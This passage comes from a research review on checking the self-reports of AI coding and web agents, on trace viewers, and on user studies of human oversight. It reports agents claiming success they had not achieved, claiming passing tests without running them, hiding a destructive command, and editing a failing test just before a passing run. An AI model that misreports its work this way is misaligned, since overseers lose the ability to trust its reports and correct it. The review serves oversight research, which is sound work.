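An unsupported claim may still be true, because a log covers only one session and someone may have created the pull request earlier. The hand coder also rejected counts such as "modified 39 files" where the log showed only a few edits and a commit, since nothing in the session could confirm the number. Even if such a claim is true, the developer shouldn't accept it based on that session.

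Claims of success deserve the most suspicion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, the record did not support nine self-reports, and in all nine the agent claimed to have completed the work. The record contradicted none of the 21 self-reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure. A developer with time to check only a few claims should therefore start with claims that the work is complete. In SWE-chat, about a third of all claims were about outcomes.

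### How often progress reports are wrong

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for developers' complaints in 20,574 code-editor and command-line sessions from 1,639 repositories. A language model extracted episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back, and a second pass removed those that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93 per cent to be genuine.

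In 22.58 per cent of the episodes, the agent misstated the status of its own work, usually by claiming success too early. Tang and colleagues call this inaccurate self-reporting. In one session, a developer asked an agent to verify a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were complete. The developer then tried the feature and got a database error because a column didn't exist.

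That percentage is a share of complaints, not of sessions or self-reports. It also leaves out every false claim that the developer never noticed, or noticed and fixed without comment, so it can't show how often agents misreport.

Inaccurate self-reporting also made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, although the overall rate of episodes per user turn fell. The growth was statistically significant in the combined data but not in editor or command-line sessions taken separately. Some of it may be due to a shift towards command-line sessions, which became more frequent over the period and had a higher share of misreporting (26.66 per cent of episodes, against 20.36 per cent in editors).

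Finding the false claims that nobody complained about requires checking a random sample of self-reports. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked a random sample of 435 self-reports from SWE-chat by hand. One researcher compared each claim with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 self-reports, or 37.24 per cent. A claim counted as unfaithful if it contradicted or went beyond the evidence, but not merely because the agent hadn't run a test.

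This is the best available estimate of how often self-reports mislead, because it doesn't depend on a lenient model or a developer's complaint. But it comes from a single corpus, and the three studies are not independent. Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of their sessions from SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues used Tang's list of complaints to study what false claims look like.

Controlled runs show less misreporting. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested fourteen agent configurations, with 18 runs each, on small repositories with one-line instructions. It counted runs in which the agent claimed passing tests without running any, hid a destructive command, or edited files and then wrote almost nothing about it. There were five such runs for Gemini CLI, two for Claude Code, and none for most configurations. However, small tasks give an agent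 less to misreport, and most of the errors that Yang and colleagues found are subtler than claiming to have run tests.

When a developer does catch a false claim, resolving the dispute takes time. Yang and colleagues followed 286 disputes in which the agent eventually conceded. Half took more than 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, and the mean was 12.7 minutes. These figures exclude the time the developer spent reading and typing.

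### Linking claims to evidence with LEDGER

If the trouble is that a reader can't tell which claims have something behind them, one remedy is to tie each claim to the step that supports it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a system that builds such links alongside an ordinary agent session. Their prototype works with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in six stages:

1. Small programs called hooks run at fixed points, such as when the user sends a prompt and before and after a tool call. They save each event. LEDGER also copies the full transcript, because hooks can miss some tool calls.
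2. A parser turns the transcript into Trace Records, which are messages, tool calls, results and similar items in a standard form. Each keeps a pointer to its original row. The parser lists rows it doesn't recognise instead of dropping them.
3. A tracing agent, separate from the one doing the work, groups the records into Evidence Nodes. One node might hold a command and its output. Files, patches, tables and plots get nodes of their own.
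4. The tracing agent groups those nodes into Workflow Nodes, which stand for phases of the task such as inspection, execution, validation and the final claim.
5. It draws labelled links between nodes. "Produces" connects a command to the file it created, "checked_by" connects a change to the test that checked it, and "supports" connects evidence to a claim.
6. The reviewer opens a claim, follows its links backwards and reads the original records at the other end.

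The first two stages use fixed rules, so a reviewer can trust their output about as much as the transcript itself. Stages three to five depend on a model's judgement. Kim and colleagues say the resulting links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and they keep the original records and the tracing agent's logs in view so reviewers can check the links.

LEDGER was evaluated on two sessions. In one, an agent cleaned hourly air-quality readings and described the typical daily pattern. Its first script failed because a software library was missing. In LEDGER's graph, a reviewer could follow the failure to the repair and successful rerun, and trace the final finding back to the table and plot it was based on.

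In the other session, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs. The function finds a shortest path that visits given points in order. The first version passed its tests. The agent then checked how the library handles missing points, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. In its closing message, the agent mentioned only one passing run. The graph of the session separated the two runs, so a reviewer could see that the first covered the path function and the second covered the safeguard.

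Two case studies show that someone can build such a graph and that it can look sensible. Kim and colleagues didn't test it with independent reviewers, compare it with a plain transcript or count how many links were correct. Neither case centered on a false final claim, so the studies don't show whether LEDGER would help a reader catch one.

### Evidence pages for web agents

A similar idea has more evidence for agents that browse the web. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a system that selects the visited pages an answer relied on, reopens them with the agent's searches and filters in place, and highlights the relevant parts. The user can then correct a filter on the page.

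HANSEL was tested on 96 runs whose steps and pages had been labelled by hand. Only a quarter of the steps were needed to verify the answer. HANSEL cut the 497 visited pages to 227, and about 80 per cent of those it selected were evidence. It missed about 14 per cent of the evidence pages, and a user who looked only at the selection would not know what was missing.

Fourteen people then checked eight answers each, half with HANSEL and half with an ordinary display of the answer and its source links. They could open the full list of steps with either display. They took an average of 130 seconds to reach a correct answer with HANSEL, versus 168 without it. Their accuracy showed no statistically significant improvement. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants gave the right one in 19 of 28 trials with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it.

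Some participants checked that the agent had taken the actions they expected and then accepted the answer, without asking whether those actions were correct. HANSEL also raised their confidence, which is a mixed benefit if they still accept wrong answers.

Zhang and colleagues found one case where an agent named the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum without using any page it had visited. HANSEL would have no evidence page to show for that answer. That absence is informative, and a reader may notice an empty space more easily than a missing sentence in a long log.

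### The step that did the work and the step that checked it

A claim about an action needs a different link from a claim about an outcome. "I edited `cli.py`" should link to the step that made the edit. "The bug is fixed" should link to a later step in which the agent checked the result, because the edit itself shows only that the agent tried something. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend this distinction and suggest that trace viewers mark outcome claims that have no such check. A viewer that did this would flag "All tests pass" in a session where no test ran.

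A wrong link can be worse than no link, because a reader who sees a link to a real step with a green result may assume that someone has already found the evidence and not look for it. Even matching a claim to the right action is difficult. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's rule ties a claim that names a file to the first logged action on that file. In the `--quiet` session, the agent read `cli.py` before editing it, so the rule picks the read instead of the edit. This mistake doesn't affect a count of matched actions, but it would send a reader to the wrong step.

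The cases Yang and colleagues collected show that a link can point to real work and still mislead. In one, the agent added calls to set up missing database tables and said the tables would now exist. The edit was real, but the setup routine discarded every instruction it received because each began with a comment. A link to the edit would seem to support the agent's claim, but only checking that the tables existed could have confirmed it.

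Links to checks have their own problems:

- **The check covered an older version.** An agent pushed a fix and reported the live service "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it described the version before the fix.
- **The work went to the wrong place.** An agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different repository from the one the pull request used.
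- **The check was too easy.** An agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and said that it should start normally. It hung as soon as the user tried it.
- **The output was incomplete.** An agent filtered a code checker's output down to its summary line and reported "All clean". The filter could hide errors, and a later check found one.

A link from a claim to a check is good only if the step tests what the claim names, on the final version and under the conditions the claim covers, and the log keeps enough of the output to show the result. In the `--quiet` session, the second test run meets these conditions, but the reader also needs to know that the agent edited the failing test just before that run. A trace viewer could show which files changed between the last failing run and the passing one.

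Programs can check some of an agent's claims without a model's judgement. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system in which each claim must cite a particular kind of evidence, such as a tool call or its arguments. The system looks at the cited events to confirm that a call happened, and searches all the recorded calls to confirm that one didn't. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate checker. For scientific agents, *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes storing the claim, its evidence and the result of checking it as separate items. A reviewer can then find every claim that lacks evidence or failed its check, without reading the well-supported ones.

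Models can judge some of the remaining claims better than the failed validation suggests. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra and gave it a list of ways self-reports go wrong. It caught 87 per cent of the claims they had marked unfaithful, and 91 per cent of its flags were correct. The same model caught 60 per cent when given a one-line request instead. Both the list and the test cases came from SWE-chat, so the detector may do worse elsewhere. It can also be too strict. In one case, it flagged an agent for not confirming that a file existed, although a successful installation normally creates that file.

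Even when a summary links correctly to a relevant test that passed, the code can still be wrong in ways the test doesn't check. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software over several stages, the agent's work passed the hidden tests in only 52.7 per cent of the stages that ended with its own tests passing. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) covers 184 failed attempts in which the last test run passed and the agent claimed success. In 93 of them, that run was the repository's own test suite, and in the rest it was the agent's own script or a narrower selection of tests. A reader who follows the link to a passing test therefore still has to ask what the tests left out.

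## Experiments on checking an agent's answer

A passing test or a link to a source helps only if the reader can judge whether it is good enough. Experiments can measure how well people do this, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, using Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent browses the web, runs code and handles files while a person supervises it. The participants worked at a large technology company and had experience with agents, so they were probably better prepared than most users. Several of the researchers had helped build Magentic-UI, which makes their unflattering results more credible.

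### Wrong results with the ordinary trace

Magentic-UI shows the agent's plan, a text description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots of the browser. Users can edit the plan, take over the browser, and approve or refuse actions that can't be undone. In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once, as they might at work. The tasks were to add a Hawaiian pizza to an online basket, save every tuna appetizer from a recipe site to a file, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

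Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in one of nine pizza attempts, five of ten recipe attempts and ten of twelve aquarium attempts. These error rates are for the person and the agent together, so they don't directly measure how often participants noticed errors. Some participants noticed a problem but couldn't get the agent to fix it.

The mistakes were small. In the failed pizza attempt, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The trace listed all three items as added and the participant believed it, but only two were in the basket. In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent could see the appetizer heading but never scrolled down to that section.

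The aquarium task shows how such a mistake gets past a reader. The family has two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and plans four visits in a year:

saving = 4 × (2*a* + *y* + *t*) − *m*

Here *a* is the adult ticket price, *y* and *t* are the prices for the older and younger child, and *m* is the total cost of the passes. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. An estimate that is $5 too high makes the saving $20 too high, but the answer still looks plausible. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them got the correct answer.

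The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, although Washington residents pay different prices. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

Ticket prices also varied by day. Three participants noticed this. One wanted the calculation based on the average price, one on the highest price and one on weekend prices. The task therefore had no single right answer until the user chose which price to use, and nobody had thought to make that choice beforehand. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else, so strict marking doesn't explain the ten failures.

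### Flowchart, citations and specification

Participants found the ordinary trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used these to check finished runs. Clicking on part of a display opened screenshots with the relevant details highlighted, and the full trace stayed available beside it.

- **Flowchart.** Boxes show the main actions and arrows show their order. A frame around several boxes marks repeated work, such as reading the reviews of six different hikes.
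- **Citation.** A short text gives the answer, its justification and a brief account of the process. Underlined names and actions open the supporting screenshots.
- **Specification.** Two lists replace the sequence of events. *Requirements* are conditions that a correct answer must meet, each with a tick if the agent met it. If the user wants a train fare for a Friday, one requirement is that the search covers Friday. *Assumptions* are choices that affect the answer but are hard to foresee, for example that a museum membership doesn't need to cover guests.

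Each display had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. Participants could judge each answer correct or incorrect, or say they had insufficient information.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Mean time on wrong answers | Mean time on all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 427 s | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 294 s | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 542 s | 525 s |

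The percentages correspond to only 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements, so the order is less certain than it looks. The tasks also differed between displays, and the specification may have had easier mistakes to find. Scoring differed slightly too. The researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement for both wrong answers in the citation display, but for only one of the two in each of the other displays.

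The specification also took longest, and its users opened the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. They may have caught more because they spent longer looking. The recorded durations include thinking aloud and typing an explanation, so they overstate how long a review would take in ordinary work.

The researchers wrote the summaries and highlighted the screenshots by hand. They call this a Wizard-of-Oz study because people did work that software would do in a real product. A program generating these displays could pick the wrong screenshot or omit an assumption, and nobody knows how much this would reduce detection.

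On average, participants liked the specification most and the ordinary Magentic-UI trace least. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the ordinary trace came first because of its detail.

### Why a reasonable process reassures people

Six participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Judging a run by its approach is tempting because readers can compare it with their own approach without opening any screenshots.

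The trouble is that wrong runs often look sensible too. Suppose that half of an agent's answers are right, and that the process looks reasonable in 95 per cent of right runs and 85 per cent of wrong ones. The probability that an answer is right, given a reasonable-looking process, is then:

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 0.53

In this invented example, the check is weak because it justifies raising the reader's confidence only from 50 per cent to 53 per cent. Feeling that they have followed the agent's logic may raise it far more.

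Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes a "goal-plan-execution gap," in which an agent can fail both when it turns the goal into a plan and when it carries out the plan. A reader who judges the process mostly judges the plan. In the aquarium task, the agent could follow a good plan at every step and still use an invented youth price.

Summarising steps makes this worse. "Looked up ticket prices on the aquarium website" fairly describes both a run in which the agent found every price and a run in which it missed one. The summary is shorter because it drops the details the reader needs to tell the two runs apart.

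A process display can still reveal a missing step. One participant realised that the agent had recommended hikes for families without checking whether the reviewers had children. The flowchart helps reveal this kind of fault because the missing step belongs in the plan. It is much less useful when the agent took every expected step but did one badly.

Removing the process entirely caused other problems. Some participants using the specification couldn't work out how the separate facts fitted together, and one said they had to go through the whole run anyway. People also use the order of events to decide what to distrust. If the agent makes a mistake early, everything that depends on it is suspect, and a list of requirements doesn't show those dependencies.

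### What requirements and assumptions add

With a list of requirements, a reader can check several specific things instead of judging whether the run looks all right. In one task, the agent had to find gyms within five miles by car of a museum in West Virginia. It returned five gyms, but only two were correct. A reader given the requirement "Each gym is within five miles by car" can check it for each gym, rather than trusting the answer because the search looked sensible.

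Listing the agent's assumptions also helps because many of them leave no step in the trace. The aquarium website has a box for Washington residents to tick, and a list of actions doesn't show that the agent left it unticked. A line such as "Assumes you are not a Washington resident" would let the user correct the choice in a few seconds. On the Seattle Children's Museum website, where all the prices are on one page, the same agent consistently assumed that the family *did* live in Washington. The agent's assumption seems to have depended on the layout of the website.

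Users often leave such choices open without realising it. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) cites research in which language models drew charts and made consequential design choices that users didn't notice. Users would find it tiresome to be asked about every choice in advance, and some choices only arise after the agent has started. Reading a list of the choices afterwards is less work, provided the list is short and puts the important ones first.

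Both lists depend on who fills them in. When the researchers prepared the displays, they ticked a requirement if the trace said the agent had met it, even if the trace was wrong. This was realistic, because software would often have little other evidence, but it means a tick can repeat the agent's mistake. In *CURA* (2026), a test of one agent on 361 desktop tasks, 90 per cent of the failed runs still ended with a claim of success, and the agent never declared that it had failed. Ticks based on such claims would be wrong in most of the runs where the user needs a warning. It would be better to check each requirement independently, just as a claim about an outcome needs a link to the step that verified it.

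### A better display and more false confidence

For the final experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the specification and the full trace on one screen. Clicking on a requirement or assumption scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a red cross meant something contradicted it, and a yellow question mark meant the agent hadn't found out whether it was met.

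Twelve new participants each checked eight finished answers, four with this display and four with a close copy of the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers varied which tasks went with which display, so differences between tasks matter less than in the earlier comparison. Participants could search the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
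|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time, wrong answer rejected | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, wrong answer accepted | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence, right answer accepted | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

The confidence scale runs from 1 to 7. Hedges' *g* is a difference divided by the spread between individual scores, with a correction for small samples. For confidence in wrong answers, the difference is 1.18 points and the typical spread is about 1.34, so *g* is 0.88 before the correction and about 0.85 after it. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

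Participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new one did not help them catch more errors. The accuracy figures correspond to 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the ordinary trace and 37 with the new display. The other published figures imply that this difference comes entirely from right answers, of which participants wrongly rejected two with the ordinary trace and none with the new display.

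The new display didn't help participants catch more errors, although those who caught one did so about 40 seconds sooner. It also meant that a team could no longer use low confidence as a reason to recheck an answer. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident on average than people who accepted a right one (3.64 against 5.05). With the new display, the two averages were almost the same, and slightly higher for the wrong answers.

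The ticks may be partly to blame, as the researchers suggest. One participant said a tick made the system seem "100% confident". Another found that the plan, requirements and assumptions all made sense and concluded that the answer was correct, but an answer can still fail a sensible requirement. People made the same mistake with the flowchart.

Participants also tended to check what was easy to check. Many redid the arithmetic or compared a screenshot with the text next to it, and missed an error elsewhere. The new display made these small checks quicker, which could explain why it saved time and raised confidence without helping participants find more errors.

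### What twelve people can establish

The study is large enough to show that a problem exists. Experienced users accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, even with a carefully prepared display and permission to search the web. Linking claims to screenshots is therefore not always enough to make people notice errors.

It can't show how often this happens elsewhere, or that the new display has no effect on accuracy, because the interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain. Even if the 24 judgements of wrong answers had come from 24 different people, detecting 13 of them (54 per cent) would be compatible with a true rate of about 35 to 72 per cent. An experiment would need roughly 140 independent judgements of wrong answers for each display, about six times as many, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 54 to 70 per cent.

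The result for speed is also uncertain, because its interval includes zero. The interval for false confidence only just excludes zero, and it is probably too narrow. It was calculated as if the 22 accepted wrong answers were independent, although one person could have contributed several. The false confidence result is also one of several comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one looks significant by chance.

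The small experiment on HANSEL's evidence pages showed much the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the Magentic-UI result was specific to that interface, but it doesn't help much in estimating the size of the effect.

The experimental setting could have hidden a benefit. Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which would help them equally with either display. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday use, especially for something unimportant. Without it, they might depend more on the display, which could help or mislead them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest combining the display with prompts that make people think before they accept an answer, but they didn't test this.

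### Showing what the agent did not find or try

Five of the ten wrong answers in the two checking studies left out something that existed. In three of them, the agent concluded there was nothing to find: no gyms with early classes near a New York park, no paintball venue near a karting track in Cologne, and no Isabelle Adjani film that met the user's conditions. The other two were incomplete lists, one of hikes in Yellowstone and one of members of Apple's board.

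A highlighted screenshot does little to rule out such an error. For example, a screenshot showing that a gym's first class starts at 6am doesn't reveal whether the agent overlooked three other gyms. In the final experiment, every participant thought the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task. One said they could check particular facts but had to trust that the search was complete.

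Separating "contradicted" from "not found" helps a little. The agent has a reason to exclude a film if the film service's page lists it as unavailable, but not if the agent never reached the page. Both cases can end in the answer "no film fits", but a reader should accept it only in the first. One participant ranked the specification highest because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the flowchart and citations made the answer seem more certain than the run justified.

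Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also propose showing dead ends and trying several routes to an answer, so that the user can see whether the results differ. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest showing which planned steps have no matching action in the log and which actions were never in the plan, a comparison that would also suit coding agents. Nobody has tested whether either idea helps readers catch more errors.

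A display of what the agent didn't do needs some limit, because there are too many unopened pages to list. The user's request or a plan can set that limit. In the recipe task, the request was for *all* the tuna appetizers, so an unopened "appetizers" section matters but an unopened desserts section doesn't. Without such a standard, an empty list of gaps is hard to interpret, and two participants were rightly suspicious when the new display listed few assumptions or none. The agent might have made none, or the person who prepared the list might have missed them.

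### Faults that pass the checks

A larger experiment suggests that people struggle most to choose a check that could expose the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it with their own inputs or question the agent. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could hand it over, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

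Each participant had six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of them. In another two it failed the checks, and a comment exposed the problem. In the remaining two it passed the checks but contained a planted fault, which the researchers call a silent defect. Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects with usable results.

Hardly anyone relied on the automatic checks alone, as the record of what participants did shows:

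| What the participant did | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two faults without following this route.

One task was to calculate a customer's balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The faulty code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. A participant who entered a $100 charge and a $100 refund would see a balance of $100 instead of zero.

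In 29 of the 71 tasks, participants stopped at the required checks or added only a generic one, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. When they did produce evidence of the fault, they understood it in 30 of 35 cases. This suggests that missing checks were a bigger problem than misunderstood evidence, and a display listing the requirements no test had covered would address that problem. Dissanayake and colleagues also propose such a display, but they didn't compare displays, so their experiment doesn't show whether it helps.

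Their results on confidence agree with the Magentic-UI study. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. People used the scale differently, so a rating was useful only when compared with the same person's other ratings.

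More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents showed no such relationship. Delegating to agents every day may not make someone better at finding the agents' mistakes.

Participants improved during the session. After seeing their results for the first three tasks, they fixed 51 per cent of the silent defects, up from 28 per cent. The share who did some extra checking stayed at about 91 per cent, so they seem to have checked better, not more often. Feedback and practice could both explain the improvement, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

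A visible failure may also make people more attentive for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers treat it as suggestive.

The detection rates also varied by task, from 8 per cent for one fault to 75 per cent for the refund error. The overall rate of 39 per cent applies only to this set of faults. Some participants may have checked less because the work had no consequences for them. One said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more in a serious case.

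### Preventing problems and correcting them

Involving people earlier may help, since they miss so many faults afterwards. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied four strategies with 48 participants and agents working on live websites. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and in how closely the person was involved.

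Strategy affected how often participants encountered a problematic action more reliably than it affected whether they corrected one they could see. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but participants' success at intervening didn't improve as much. No strategy was best on every subjective measure. The strategies differed most clearly in trust, and those differences depended on the context.

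The distinction matters because the two effects combine. If *e* is the probability that an agent takes a problematic action and *r* is the probability that the person corrects it, the probability that the problem remains is:

*e* × (1 − *r*)

If, for illustration, *e* were 40 per cent and *r* were 30 per cent, 28 per cent of runs would end with an uncorrected problem. Halving *e* would reduce this to 14 per cent. To get the same improvement through correction alone, *r* would have to rise to 65 per cent. If helping people correct problems is as hard as these experiments suggest, prevention is the easier way to reduce harm.

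This is a good reason to discuss a plan with an agent before it starts, and it fits the behavior of the developers who reviewed plans closely and then stopped watching. But a sensible plan that helps an agent avoid mistakes can also lead a reader to believe the finished answer is right.

Chen and colleagues also found that intervention depended on whether people recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement, and not only on having a button to stop the agent. The aquarium task had such a moment, when the agent left the residency box empty, but the ordinary trace displayed it no more prominently than any other step.

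## Experiments on trace viewers for developers

Developers who build agents usually open a trace because a run has failed. Unlike the people who checked Magentic-UI's answers, they already know something is wrong, but they have to find out where, sometimes among hundreds of steps. Several research groups have built trace viewers to help them, and a few have measured how well people read traces with these viewers. The viewers share a handful of techniques, each of which makes some faults easier to see and others easier to miss.

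### Grouping and folding steps

A viewer can shorten a trace by putting neighbouring steps under one heading. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) does this for reasoning text without tool calls. The system splits DeepSeek-R1's reasoning at line breaks and numbers the pieces. Gemini 2.5 Pro then sorts consecutive pieces into up to four phases: defining the problem, reaching a first solution, checking and refining it, and settling on an answer. It also divides the phases into subphases and writes a short summary of each. Readers first see the phases, either as blocks that fill the screen or along a timeline, and can click through to the original text.

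*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which works with the open-source coding agent OpenCode. It divides a task into cards, each covering one subtask or subagent. Inside a card, icons joined by arrows show the actions in order. An icon's size shows how long the action took, and its opacity shows how many tokens it used. Hovering over an icon shows the action's arguments and output, and clicking it opens the matching place in the conversation.

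A heading can be accurate and still mislead. In the date-parser run, "inspect", "fix" and "verify" would be accurate headings, but step six would come under "verify", and a hurried reader might be reassured by that.

Folding goes further and merges repeated actions into one row. Agents often repeat actions, and a loop of twelve identical edits is easier to grasp as "edit `cli.py`, 12 times" than as twelve rows. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) presents a debugger for coding agents that condenses repetitive text in a similar way. A model summarises each message in one sentence. It also receives the preceding message so that it can describe only what changed, which leaves out the standing instructions that each prompt repeats.

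The viewer could fold together steps that differ. Both test runs in the date-parser example are named `run_command`, so folding by name would show "run_command, twice" and hide the exclusion. A safe rule would fold only steps whose arguments and results also match.

### Branches, error marks and file changes

When an agent hands work to subagents, a single list mixes their steps together. VibeTrace draws each subagent as its own branch. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name for supervising many long-running agents, which it draws as workers at desks in an office. Subagents appear as small figures beside the main agent's desk, and the user can open each one's trace.

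VibeTrace also colours failed actions red. One developer used it while an agent compared two ways to build a chat interface, with a subagent for each. He saw three red icons in one branch and opened them in turn. The first was a search that hit a rate limit, but later searches worked, so that error did no harm. The other two were a command with too much text and a call to a tool that the subagent didn't have. The agent had no permission to write files, so it never produced the web page he had asked for. The colour helped him find the right part of the trace, but he still had to work out which errors mattered, and he got the explanation from the run's final summary.

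As in a span tree, a red mark appears only where the software recorded an error.

File changes show what an agent did to a project, regardless of what the agent or its tools reported. Coding agents often work on a private copy and hand over only the final version, so the intermediate versions are lost. AgentStepper saves the project after every tool call and lists the changes like a commit history, with the altered lines one click away.

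### Stepping through a run and restarting it

AgentStepper works like a debugger, which lets programmers pause a program, look at its state and run it one instruction at a time. It can pause an agent before and after each model response and each tool call, and the developer can edit what comes next. They can change a prompt to test whether better wording would have helped, or change a tool's result to see, for example, how the agent handles an error it hasn't met yet. Hutter and Pradel had to change about 40 lines of code in each of three existing agents to connect them to AgentStepper.

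Restarting lets a developer go back to an earlier step and try something else. Epperson, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, interviewed five developers who wanted this because they had to rerun a whole task to test each fix. The resulting tool, AGDebugger, works with teams of agents that send each other messages:

1. Before each message, it saves the state of every agent.
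2. The developer picks an earlier message and edits it, or leaves it unchanged to try again.
3. The tool restores the saved states and continues the run from that message.
4. It draws the old and new runs as parallel columns, lined up at the point where they split.

VibeTrace offers the same for a coding agent. One participant had asked for a meal-suggestion app and disliked the colours the agent chose. He went back to the step just before the agent started building, told it to settle the design with him first, and kept the earlier discussion about features.

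AGDebugger saves a web page's address and scroll position but not the state of the page's scripts or of the server behind it, so a restart only approximately restores the agents' earlier state. A restart also can't take back an email that an agent has already sent.

A restart can also succeed by luck, because the same agent may act differently each time. If an agent would succeed from a certain step 40 per cent of the time without any help, a useless edit would appear to work just as often, and three restarts in a row would all succeed about 6 per cent of the time. A developer should therefore restart several times with the edit and several times without it. *InconLens*, a system by Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026), helps with the comparison by showing where several runs of the same task diverge. The evidence for it comes from a case study and interviews with experts.

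### Recording judgements while reading

A developer who finds a bad step may want to record it for someone else, or for a later attempt to improve the agent. Agent Trajectory Explorer, the viewer by Desmond and colleagues, lets the reader mark any thought or action as good or bad. Marking is quick and applies to one step instead of the whole run, but it doesn't record a reason. If step six of the date-parser run were marked bad, the next reader couldn't tell whether the problem was the exclusion itself or the agent's failure to run the file later. Desmond and colleagues planned to add comments and a way to rewrite steps.

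*TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) requires much more work from readers. The tool is for program-repair agents, which receive a bug and try to produce a patch. It splits each step into a thought, an action and a result, and the reader labels how these relate. For example, when a test fails, the reader labels the link to the agent's next thought "informative" if the agent uses the failure to plan a fix, or "misinterpretation" if the agent draws the wrong conclusion from it. The twelve labels also include "repetition", "contradiction" and "no influence". TraceView then draws the run as a graph, which the reader can filter to show, for example, only the places where the agent ignored a result.

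Such labels could reveal faults that no error message records, but they take a long time to produce. Sajadi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people labelled 14,000 pairs from 120 repair runs, or about 117 per run, and the first round took months. A developer with one broken run could hardly justify that much work, though it makes sense for a study of why repair agents fail.

Five computer science researchers tried TraceView and completed a survey. Their median rating for its efficiency compared with raw logs was 5 out of 5, but their ratings for whether the graph could be understood without guessing ranged from 1 to 5. They wanted short descriptions on the nodes instead of names like T0 and A0, and found some of the diagonal links hard to interpret. The survey measured opinions and did not test whether participants understood a run correctly.

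### Four comparisons with plainer displays

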